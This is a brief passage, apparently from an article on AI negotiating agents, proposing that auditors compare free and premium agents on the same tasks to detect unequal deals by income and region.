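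To detect unequal treatment, auditors could have a provider's free and premium agents negotiate the same task with the same counterparts, then compare the deals. Sharp and colleagues recommend measuring such differences and how access to agents varies by income and region. Regulators could then see whether people with cheaper agents lose a few cents on a purchase or consistently get worse terms on loans, rent and insurance.
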